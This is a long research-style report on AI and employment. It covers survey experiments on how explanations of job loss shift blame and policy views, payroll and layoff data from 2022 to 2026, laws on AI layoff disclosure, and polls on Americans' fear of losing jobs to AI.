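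Poor recall would make the measured effects too small. If the article influenced only the half who took in the cause, its effect on the benefits share among them would be about 6 points instead of 3. Poor recall also suggests that public beliefs would be hard to correct, since many people could not name a cause they had read twice a few minutes earlier.

Information about technology may affect support for limits on automation more than support for any other policy, but many surveys don't ask about such limits. Wu, whose *Misattributed blame* linked automation risk to hostility to trade and immigration, later ran an experiment with invented news articles. Ladreit reports that articles blaming automation had no average effect on support for restricting trade or immigration, but increased demand for restricting companies' use of new technology. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego,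 Kuo and colleagues, 2021) found that people in Spain who worried about technology wanted to slow it down, but neither their worries nor their actual risk was strongly related to support for compensation. Few Spaniards overall wanted to slow technology down, and most thought its effects at work were positive.

### Who gets the blame for a closed plant

Newspapers usually give a reason when they report a plant closure. Brutger and Guisinger tested how much that reason matters with almost 6,000 people in the United States and Canada in the summer of 2020. Everyone read that General Motors would close several plants, with at least 1,500 jobs at risk at each. A control group read only this, while the others also read one of four explanations: changing market conditions, the cost of new tariffs on steel and aluminium, foreign competition after tariff cuts, or the coronavirus pandemic.

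In the control group, 41 percent blamed the company's management, 32 percent blamed government policies and 27 percent chose other reasons. Attributing the closures to high tariffs increased the share who blamed the government by 27 points, and the opposite explanation, low tariffs, increased it by about 16. The pandemic explanation reduced blame for General Motors by 12 points without increasing blame for the government.

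Policy preferences changed much less. On a five-point scale, support for reducing trade barriers fell by 0.09 when people read that low tariffs had caused the closures, and rose by 0.08 when they read that high tariffs had. No explanation affected support for unemployment benefits, wage supplements or retraining. Brutger and Guisinger suggest that hearing similar explanations repeatedly could have a larger effect.

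None of the explanations named automation. The market-conditions explanation came closest. It mentioned the company's plans to invest in electric and self-driving cars but mainly blamed falling demand for traditional ones, and it had no effect on views of trade. The experiment therefore shows how easily a news report can redirect blame, but not how people would react to a report that machines had replaced the workers.

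### Learning about one's own risk

Most people in the factory experiments were reading about someone else's job. In March and April 2022, Golin and Rauh asked 4,284 American workers aged 24 to 54 to estimate the chance that they themselves would lose their job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots and AI (*The Impact of Fear of Automation*, 2022). The average estimate was about 35 percent.

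Half the workers then saw a second figure, the average risk for people in similar jobs. The survey told some of them that it came from economists at Oxford and others that it came from people like themselves. In fact, all the figures were averages of other workers' guesses from a 2020 survey. Golin and Rauh were not trying to give workers the true risk, which nobody knows. They wanted to change workers' beliefs by different amounts, so they estimated an equation of this form:

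support for redistribution = a × (saw a figure) + b × (figure shown − own estimate) + c × own estimate + other characteristics

A worker who guessed 20 percent and saw 45 percent got news 25 points worse than expected, while one who guessed 60 percent and saw the same figure got news 15 points better. The difference between those amounts identifies *b*, the effect of worse news.

The value of *b* for bad news of 100 points is 0.22 standard deviations in the study's main table but 0.34 in the accompanying text. If the table is right, bad news of 25 points would increase support for redistribution by only about 0.06 standard deviations, on top of a similar effect from seeing any figure at all. Bad news of at least 50 points had larger effects, raising the average income tax rate that workers preferred by 4 points and their stated likelihood of joining a union by 9 points. Workers also wanted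 a larger universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The amount more than doubled by Golin and Rauh's measure, though that measure gives a lot of weight to people who had wanted none. Workers did not become more likely to say they would retrain or change occupation.

Comparing workers without an experiment would have suggested that fear of automation affects tax preferences much more than the experiment found. Among those who saw no figure, people with no fear of automation preferred an average income tax rate below 15 percent, while those certain of losing their jobs preferred about 33 percent. In the experiment, bad news of 100 points raised the preferred rate by only 1.9 points. The true effect of fear may be larger, because workers probably did not fully believe the figure, but much of the 18-point gap probably reflects other differences between fearful and confident workers.

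This is the best evidence that information about automation can increase demand for redistribution. It is of little use for studying misattribution, because the main results do not cover tariffs or immigration. Workers who want higher taxes and a basic income after learning about their own risk could also want fewer imports.

### Costs, benefits and fairness

News about automation often describes the lost jobs without mentioning lower prices or new jobs. *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) used a March 2022 survey of about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States to test whether a fuller account would change opinions. One group read an article in which a worker said that new technology would put up to 150 people out of work. A second read that some jobs would go, others would appear and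 prices could fall. A third saw four tables of specific changes in jobs, wages and prices.

People rated the fairness of the company's decision at 3.23 out of 5 after reading only about the costs, 3.68 after the general account of costs and benefits, and 3.37 after the tables. The tables may have been less persuasive because the benefits were smaller than people had imagined. On average, the tables showed 67 new skilled jobs and 100 lost unskilled ones. Lower prices affected the ratings more than anything else in the tables. Halving the product's price raised the rating from 3.19 to 3.52.

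The three groups gave almost the same ratings to eight policies, including retraining, a basic income, job guarantees, a tax on automation and restrictions on trade and immigration. Retraining was the most popular in every group. But all three groups had read that technology was responsible, so the experiment can't show whether being told this affected what they wanted.

Political arguments about unfairness may increase support for redistribution more than information does. Magistro and colleagues describe a British experiment, published by Jeffrey in 2021, that presented automation in politicized language. This language made people more likely to consider the resulting inequality unfair, which in turn increased their support for redistribution.

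### A date for transformative AI

The government's response to AI may depend on whether the public thinks the change is near. In March 2024, Zhang and Anil Menon surveyed 2,440 American adults about transformative AI, which usually means AI that would change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Participants read a forecast that it would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, except for a control group, which read none. Reading about an early arrival made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but had little effect on their support for retraining or a basic income.

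This fits Zhang's earlier studies and suggests that warnings alone, even with a date, may not create much demand for policy. But a forecast is easier to dismiss than a layoff, and people who doubted the date had no reason to change their minds. The experiment tested responses to predictions of AI job losses, so it doesn't show how people would respond to the losses themselves.

### Why the experiments disagree

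Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different comparison groups. In Rodrik and Di Tella's data, 16 percent of people who read that automation caused job losses chose import restrictions. That was 6 points more than among people who read about no job losses, but 15 points less than among people who read that production was moving to Cambodia. The same result can be reported as automation increasing protectionism or reducing it. Ladreit compared automation with layoffs of unknown cause and found no difference. That comparison is the best test of telling people a cause when they have none in mind. The Cambodia comparison is closer to a test of correcting a mistaken belief, because it shows what people want when they believe in one cause and not the other.

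The form of the question also affects the answers. Rodrik and Di Tella allowed one answer, so people who chose tariffs could not also choose financial assistance. Ladreit let people support every policy, and many did. Letting people approve of everything can hide a small change in priorities that could be clear if they had to choose.

Personal risk explains only part of the remaining difference. Golin and Rauh told workers about the risk to their own occupations and found effects on support for redistribution. Zhang also told people about their own risk and found no change in policy views, though Golin and Rauh consider that result inconclusive. Golin and Rauh gave some workers very bad news and asked them for specific amounts, such as a tax rate or a monthly payment, which may have made a change easier to detect.

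### Can a short article stand in for years of job loss?

The experiments could understate how strongly people would react to real displacement, because reading a paragraph about a closed factory is very different from losing a job, struggling to pay a mortgage and watching a town decline for ten years. They could also overstate the effect of information, because participants read one clear explanation with nobody to contradict it and answered straight away. Outside a survey, an employer, a union and two political parties may all give different reasons for the same closure. Rodrik and Di Tella left open whether the effects they measured would last.

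Some evidence suggests that losing work makes people more responsive to information about automation. Ladreit describes an American experiment by Jeffrey and Matakos in which information about automation and inequality had little effect on most people, but those who had been laid off or suspended from work during the pandemic became more supportive of redistribution. Ladreit did not find the same pattern among people who had ever been unemployed, but some of them had probably been unemployed many years earlier.

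Golin and Rauh's results also suggest that some people might respond by withdrawing from politics. Workers who received worse news about their own risk became more likely to say they would not vote, by about 5 points for 100 points of bad news. The estimate is uncertain, but it is consistent with what Chugunova and colleagues found in the United States, where turnout fell in counties more exposed to robots. People in those counties had lived with the effects for years.

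## AI and employment since 2022: what statistics and employers show

Participants in the survey experiments read that technology had taken people's jobs, but it is much less certain that AI has taken many. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made generative AI widely known, in November 2022. Four years later, American statistics still showed no broad loss of jobs that economists could trace to AI. The best evidence of displacement is that employers have hired fewer people in their early twenties for the jobs most exposed to AI, though economists disagree about how much of this decline is due to AI.

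### The gap among young workers

In August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to other workers. Their data came from ADP, the largest American payroll company. A year later, Brynjolfsson and colleagues extended the study to June 2026. They followed the same firms monthly from January 2021, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a time, and divided occupations into fifths by how much of the work large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could do.

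Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three:

gap = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19 percent

The 19 percent is therefore how far exposed jobs fell short of the level they would have reached if they had grown as fast as the others. The table applies the study's percentages to 100 young workers.

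| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | If exposed jobs had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 57 | 51 | 63 |
| Other three fifths | 43 | 47 | 47 |
| Total | 100 | 98 | 110 |

The shortfall in exposed jobs is 12, but only six of those jobs disappeared, and the number of young workers fell by two. Even if AI caused the whole gap, 12 probably overstates the number of jobs lost, because some young people who couldn't get an exposed job will have taken a less exposed one. Each of them lowers the first row and raises the second, which widens the gap.

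Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment rose by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth.

The headline figure rose from 13 percent to 16 percent in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' November 2025 version, and then to 19 percent. The first two estimates adjusted for whether each firm was growing or shrinking, but the latest does not. Without that adjustment, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it widened by four points in eleven months. In a summary of the update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that estimates using the older method still point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to choices in the analysis.

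The gap opened because employers hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. The rate at which young workers left or lost those jobs fell at least as much as the rate for other young workers.

The most direct evidence that AI reduced young workers' employment comes from how people use it. The AI company Anthropic classifies conversations with its chatbot Claude by whether users hand over a task or work through it with the chatbot. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users mostly handed over tasks, but not where they mostly worked through them with Claude. If AI is the cause, economists detected its effect in under three years, compared with about 25 years for industrial robots.

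### Interest rates, over-hiring and degrees

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to cut back. A programmer who couldn't find a first job in 2023 might have blamed AI, higher interest rates or over-hiring during the pandemic. Over-hiring remained a plausible cause for years. In Fortune (2025), Andy Challenger, whose firm counts layoffs, said some industries were still correcting after the pandemic boom.

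Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that the gap remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations. They also compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while adjusting for other differences between them. This analysis used firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjusted for | Difference in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
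| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. Adjusting for education, however, halves the estimate and leaves it only marginally significant. With all three adjustments, it is not significant.

The result for education has two interpretations. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, and jobs exposed to AI happen to employ many of them. Or AI may be causing their difficulties because it is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. In that case, adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's effect. The study found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which favours the second interpretation.

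A general slowdown in hiring could also produce much of the pattern. Workers leave the 22-to-25 group by getting older, so a firm that stops recruiting soon has few of them left. This happens faster in occupations that people enter after university than in warehouse work, where a 22-year-old may have started at 18. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that hiring for exposed jobs fell by more than this would explain. They also found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds, though that group is small and its figures are volatile.

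More and less exposed occupations were already following different paths before ChatGPT, especially in the pandemic, when office workers were more likely to keep their jobs. By November 2022 exposed occupations were back to roughly their pre-pandemic position, and they have since fallen well below it, so a return to normal alone would not explain the decline. The decline could still have some other cause that began in 2022. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, describes similar falls in the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain beginning that year, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of it.

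The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and occupations exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call their results descriptive and do not claim to measure how much of the gap AI caused.

### National and foreign data

Studies of the whole workforce have mostly found little effect from AI on employment. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, reasoned that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the most exposed occupations would be falling. In an article for Brookings, a think tank, they reported that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) reports the lab's findings that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the change had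 begun before AI was in wide use, and that exposure to AI was unrelated to changes in employment or unemployment.

Yale's results and the ADP study are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 hold fewer than a tenth of the jobs in the ADP sample, so even a 12 percent shortfall in their employment is little more than 1 percent of all jobs. That shortfall built up over three and a half years, and a measure covering every age group could easily miss it.

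Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no measurable effect on either, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small effects. This is strong evidence that early chatbots did not harm Danes who already had jobs, but weaker evidence about people whom employers never hired. The data are also from before AI could carry out long tasks by itself.

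### Few layoffs and few openings

New claims for unemployment benefits, among the quickest indicators of trouble in the American labour market, gave no sign of it in autumn 2026. In October, *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reported that weekly claims had been below 200,000 for a month, which had rarely happened since the 1960s. A later figure of 181,000, reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026), was the lowest since 1969, when the labour force was less than half its present size.

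Americans were pessimistic about finding work. In a September survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, they on average put their chance of finding another job within three months of a layoff at 46 percent, close to the record low.

Benefit claims would be low even if AI were keeping many young people out of work, because a graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim. Firms' survey answers also suggest that AI's effects are more likely to show up in hiring. The New York Fed surveyed businesses in New York and northern New Jersey about AI in August 2025. Its research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reported that very few had laid anyone off because of AI, but some had scaled back hiring.

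### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes the most widely quoted count of AI layoffs. Every month it totals the job cuts American employers have announced and sorts them by the reason given. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023. The totals below come from the firm's own report (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*) and from CME Group (2026). The AI counts for the year come from *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), and those for the autumn come from *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026).

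| Period | Announced job cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | about 1,300 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

AI's share of announced job cuts quadrupled partly because there were fewer cuts for other reasons. The leading reason for cuts in 2025 was the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's campaign to shrink the federal government, which accounted for 293,753 cuts through November, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). If total cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share in 2026 would have been 12 percent.

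Employers attributed about 13,000 job cuts a month to AI in 2026. That is small compared with ordinary turnover, in which they lay off or discharge well over a million people a month. A million lost jobs in a year would take about 83,000 cuts a month, roughly six times the number attributed to AI.

CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, advises caution with the Challenger count because it mixes immediate layoffs with ones planned for later. In November 2026, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would use automation to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Announced cuts in Ohio, where the company is based, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later. Consumer-products firms nationwide announced 16,807. One company's four-year plan may therefore explain most of the jump in AI layoffs, and some of the automation may be ordinary machinery rather than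 AI.

The count leaves out most attrition and every job that firms never create. It also depends on how strictly the tracker defines a cause. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) reports that SkillSyncer, another tracker, had recorded 267 layoff events by July 2026, with AI or automation cited as a contributing cause in 56 percent of them.

### Reasons to name AI and reasons to hide it

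A chief executive who attributes layoffs to AI can present them to investors as progress, which is less embarrassing than citing over-hiring or weak sales. Critics call this "AI washing". But blaming AI can also anger workers and politicians, so a company may give different reasons to different audiences.

In early 2024, Carol Tomé, chief executive of the parcel company UPS, said that new technology, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. For example, salespeople could now prepare proposals without asking pricing experts. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers, according to Fortune (2024).

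In 2026 Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, cut its staff from about 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 and told shareholders that AI was the reason. Block had roughly tripled its workforce between 2019 and 2023, so over-hiring could explain much of the cut. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many of the 4,000 jobs AI could do. Amazon announced about 30,000 job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026 while investing heavily in AI, but said it was reducing bureaucracy.

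Even formal disclosures can be vague about AI's effect on jobs. In its annual filing for 2026, Oracle reported that its workforce had shrunk from 162,000 to 141,000. It also said that using AI had led to staff reductions, but not how many. Oracle was also spending huge sums on data centres. A company that cuts staff to pay for AI equipment could truthfully call the layoffs AI-related, even if no software has taken over the work.

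Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) gives a useful test from Challenger's firm and the data company Lightcast: a credible plan specifies the work AI will change. Tomé's pricing example meets this test, though it covers only a few of the jobs UPS cut. These cases show that an employer's stated reason is unreliable, but not whether employers as a group exaggerate or understate AI's role.

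### New York's checkbox and the reporting bills

The federal WARN Act of 1988 requires employers to give notice of large layoffs but not to say why they are making them. New York has its own version of the law, and in March 2025 the state began asking on its form whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers who answer yes must name the technology, according to National Law Review.

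In the first year that New York's layoff notices had a checkbox for AI, no employer ticked it. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* counted more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers. If AI had accounted for the same share of these layoffs as it did in Challenger's national count for 2025, notices citing it would have covered about 1,300 workers. In December 2026, Giella also reported no notices citing AI.

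AI layoffs are concentrated in a few companies, so New York could have had unusually few. But a count of zero is hard to reconcile with what executives were telling investors. Some firms may have exaggerated AI's role in public, and others may have avoided admitting it to a regulator. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, blamed the form, saying that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is compulsory.

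Other states have since gone further. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to address in layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed a similar law on September 30. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the California law requires extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, but leaves the size thresholds unchanged, so small layoffs will still go unreported. The law takes effect in July 2027, and the state will then publish quarterly totals.

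New York's legislature passed a more ambitious bill in June 2026, the AI Labor Information Act. Public companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would have to report each year how many workers AI had displaced, how many it had led them to hire, and how working hours had changed. They would also have to report jobs they had chosen not to refill because of AI, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). No existing American rule measures attrition this way. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by early September, when lawmakers were pressing her to act, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). She has until the end of the year to sign or veto it.

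Critics doubt that firms could answer accurately. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that most AI tools make workers more productive and do not directly replace them, so firms would interpret the questions in different ways. The objection is strongest for jobs never created, because a firm knows when it leaves a departing clerk's job unfilled but can only guess how many clerks it would have hired without AI. Jerome faced the same difficulty with machines in the 1920s.

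Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. According to Giella, the bill would require firms and federal agencies to report layoffs linked to AI to the Department of Labor, and the combined figures would be published in a report. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. The bill had not become law by early December, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

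## What the public believes about AI and job loss, 2022 to 2026

There is no official count of the jobs lost to AI. By 2026, about half of workers thought AI was already taking opportunities from people starting their careers, and about 3 percent said they had lost a job to it. As for future losses, roughly a quarter of workers worried that technology would make their own job obsolete, and nearly eight in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country.

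### Expecting fewer jobs

Most Americans expected AI to reduce employment before there was much evidence that it had. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on surveys run with Bentley University, found that 79 percent thought AI would reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years. The figure was 73 percent in 2025 and 75 percent before that.

In June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference over the next 20 years. Seventy-one percent chose "fewer jobs", up from 64 percent in 2024, and 5 percent chose "more jobs" (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

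These increases are small compared with the share of people who already held the belief. In Pew's 2015 survey, 65 percent expected that within 50 years robots and computers would do much of the work done by humans. Because most people expect job losses in nearly every survey, that expectation is weak evidence that they have noticed losses happening.

The change among young adults is more informative. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who expected fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent in two years, while among people over 65 it rose from 58 to 63. In the Bentley surveys, the share of under-30s who expected fewer jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent in one year, and the share who expected AI to create jobs fell from 14 to 5 percent. Young people were catching up with their elders, who had been more pessimistic. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) still found them somewhat less likely than older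 people to expect job losses.

People can expect AI to reduce the number of jobs without expecting it to weaken the economy. In October 2026 the polling firm CivicScience asked more than 7,300 adults online about several possible effects of AI. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz 2026) reports the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative ones, which was +10 for faster economic growth and −30.4 for more jobs.

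### Fear for one's own job

Gallup has the longest record of workers' concern about their own jobs. In the same surveys that cover offshoring, it asks workers whether they are worried "that your job will become obsolete because of technology" in the near future. The table combines Gallup's published series with later figures from Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) and from *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a summary of the same survey by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

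| Percent of workers worried | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job will become obsolete | 13 | 15 | 17 | 15 | 22 | 20 | 27 |
| Being laid off | 19 | 18 | 15 | 18 | 20 | not given | 24 |

The worry rose by 7 points twice, with a small dip between 2023 and 2025. Gallup interviewed only 491 workers in 2023, and in samples of that size a change between two surveys has to be about 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Both rises are slightly larger than that, but the dip is smaller and may be due to chance.

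The first rise came almost entirely from college graduates. According to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*, the share of graduates who were worried rose from 8 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2023, while the share among other workers stayed at about 24 percent. Lydia Saad, Gallup's director of US social research, made the same point to Marketplace (2023), which noted that workers without degrees had always been more worried. The question does not mention AI, but ChatGPT is the most likely reason, because it came out between the two surveys and could do office work, and none of the other five worries on Gallup's list rose significantly.

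The second rise was broader. Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian news report on the Gallup survey, describes increases among workers with and without degrees. By August 2026, 34 percent of people aged 18 to 44 were worried, compared with 19 percent of those 45 and over.

People can worry about losing their job without thinking it likely. In February 2026, Gallup asked a different sample how likely technology was to eliminate their job within five years, and 18 percent thought it likely, up from 15 percent in 2025, as LatestLY (2026) reported. In most of Gallup's surveys since 2023, only 3 to 4 percent have called it "very likely", according to Gallup (2026).

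A Reuters/Ipsos poll in June 2026 produced a much higher figure. Konduparty (2026) reported that 53 percent of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone else in their household out of work, while 37 percent did not. Part of the difference from Gallup's 27 percent is arithmetic, because a household can have several jobs to worry about. Suppose everyone lived with one other worker, and had a 27 percent chance of worrying about each of the two jobs:

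share worried about at least one job = 1 − (0.73 × 0.73) = 47 percent

That is an upper limit for two-worker households at this level of worry, because someone who fears for one job will often fear for the other too. Reuters/Ipsos also set no time limit, while Gallup asked about the near future. So the two polls are compatible, and the 53 percent does not measure the share of people who fear for their own job.

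### Are the most exposed people the most afraid?

Workers in industries that use AI heavily are more likely to say it has made their jobs feel less secure. In a May 2026 survey by CNBC and SurveyMonkey, 37 percent of technology workers said this, compared with 25 percent in finance and business services and 9 percent in construction and skilled trades. So did 25 percent of graduates, compared with 16 percent of other workers (CNBC, 2026).

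Other polls show no pattern or the opposite one. The Reuters/Ipsos results were similar across education levels. In a June 2026 poll of registered voters, about 40 percent of those with a high-school education or less were "very concerned" about AI replacing their jobs, and AM 1460 The Answer's *Poll* (2026) reported greater concern among less educated voters.

Gallup's 2023 results suggest why. Low-paid workers were about twice as likely as well-paid ones to fear that technology would make their job obsolete, but they were also more afraid of everything else on the list:

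| Percent of workers worried, by household income | Under $50,000 | $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Job will become obsolete | 36 | 17 |
| Being laid off | 37 | 15 |
| Hours will be cut | 38 | 13 |
| Wages will be reduced | 33 | 20 |
| Company will move jobs overseas | 17 | 4 |

Only 80 of the workers had household incomes under $50,000, so the figures in that column could easily be off by 10 points. The pattern is still clear and resembles Buzzelli's finding that people in Europe who felt insecure at work worried more about technology, globalization and migration. People with precarious jobs have good reason to worry about losing them, whatever the cause.

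The level of fear is therefore a poor guide to exposure, but changes in it are a better one. Chatbots suddenly made graduates' work look easier to automate, and between 2021 and 2023 graduates were the group whose fear rose. CNBC avoided the problem in another way, by asking specifically whether AI had made people feel less secure. Both results fit what economists know about which jobs AI can do.

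### From the country's jobs to one's own

In earlier decades, people could be alarmed for years about a threat to the country's jobs without expecting to be affected themselves. In Gallup's surveys, the share of workers who worried that their own job would move overseas never rose above 13 percent, even while about half of Americans saw foreign trade as a threat to the economy. With AI, the two kinds of concern have evidently grown together so far. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of adults who expected AI to reduce American jobs rose by 6 points, and the share of workers who feared for their own job rose by 7. The gap between the two shares was 53 points in 2025 and 52 in 2026, though its size means little because the surveys covered different people and periods.

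Using AI at work may make people worry more about their own jobs. In February 2026, Gallup found more frequent use of AI at work and more alarm that new technology would replace people's jobs (Sanders 2026). Gallup's analysis of four surveys between 2023 and early 2026 also found that employees who used AI frequently were more afraid of being displaced, except where management was well organized. Trying AI could worry people by showing them how much of their job it can do. But people in exposed jobs also have more opportunity to use AI, and might have been just as worried if they had never tried it.

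Stories about other people's job losses spread much further than the losses themselves. In August 2026, Axios and the polling firm Generation Lab found that more than a quarter of young adults had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. That could be true even if very few people had lost one. If 1 percent of people had, and everyone knew 30 people well enough to hear about it:

share who know of a case = 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26 percent

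People who lose jobs tend to know one another, which would lower the share of young adults who know someone displaced, but many young adults know more than 30 people, which would raise it. A small amount of displacement can therefore give a large minority a personal example, and some of those examples will be mistaken.

### Do people think it is happening now?

Few pollsters have asked directly whether AI is already causing job losses. CNBC's survey came closest in May 2026, when 53 percent of workers and 65 percent of students said that AI was taking away job opportunities for entry-level workers. Fewer workers said the same about mid-career jobs (46 percent) or senior ones (29 percent).

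That ordering matches the ADP payroll data, in which employment in exposed jobs fell behind for workers aged 22 to 25 but not for older ones. A general dislike of AI would not obviously produce that ordering. But Brynjolfsson and his colleagues had published their findings nine months earlier, and many workers could have been repeating what they had read. CNBC's result also comes from one survey, so it shows that half of workers held this belief by then, but not when the share first reached half.

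Other survey questions about the present don't mention a cause. Since 2022, Pew has asked how concerned people are that those who want work can't find it. Brown and Rothschild report that the share who were "very concerned" rose from 27 percent in July 2022 to 48 percent in October 2026. The biggest jump between consecutive surveys, from 31 to 40 percent, came during 2024. In an undated CBS News poll, people were four times as likely to think their area had fewer good jobs than five years earlier as to think it had more, although most workers felt at least somewhat secure in their own jobs. People had noticed that work was hard to find, but these answers don't show whether they blamed AI.

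None of these polls made people choose between AI, trade, immigration and a weak economy as the main cause of job losses. That question would best measure misattribution, because someone who tells one pollster that AI is taking entry-level jobs might tell another that immigrants or interest rates matter more.

### People who say they lost a job to AI

The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,250 employed American adults for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon between July 30 and August 4, 2026. Asked whether they had lost a job since 2023 "due to AI, such as AI's automation of your previous job's tasks", about 3 percent said yes and 95 percent said no. In Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), Dixon, a self-described AI pessimist, called it surprising that so few had lost jobs to AI. About 6 percent of respondents said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9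 percent credited AI with a promotion or advancement.

About 164 million Americans were employed in October 2026, so 3 percent would be 4.9 million people. Employers attributed only about 197,000 announced job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2025 and 2026 combined, roughly one twenty-fifth as many. Their announcements leave out many small layoffs, but probably not nearly all of the losses.

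Some of the 3 percent who said yes, about 38 people, probably did so by mistake. If 2 percent of the other respondents clicked the wrong answer or misremembered, they would account for 24 of the 38. Workers may also guess wrongly about why they lost a job. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) quotes a freelance writer in New Jersey who had recently lost a job writing letters to government officials and suspected that AI had played a part. Someone in that position could answer Dixon's question either way, and about as many respondents were "not sure" as said yes.

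The survey has a bias in the other direction too, because it left out everyone without a job. A worker who lost a job to AI could take part only after finding another, or if they had a second job all along. This matters less for the total than one might expect. In October 2026, 3.2 million unemployed people had lost a job or finished a temporary one. If every one of them blamed AI, which is absurd, the share of the labour force reporting a loss would still be only:

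(4.9 million + 3.2 million) ÷ 170.7 million = 4.7 percent

This calculation leaves out people who lost jobs and have stopped looking for work. More seriously, the survey's results on the consequences of job loss are biased because it includes people who found work again but nobody who is still out of work. The results for promotions have the same bias, since people whose careers AI has helped are more likely to be employed.

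Surveying the jobless as well would not solve the largest problem. The best evidence of displacement by AI is weak hiring of young people, and a graduate who was never hired could truthfully say they had not lost a job.

### Britain and elsewhere

In August 2025 a poll for Britain's Trades Union Congress, the federation of most British unions, found that half of adults were concerned about AI's effect on their job, according to a Guardian report reprinted in prorevnews' *Polls* (2025). That is about twice the share of American workers who told Gallup they feared becoming obsolete, but it does not show that Britons are more afraid, because the British question covered any effect on people's jobs. Their biggest worries included changes to their terms of employment as well as job loss.

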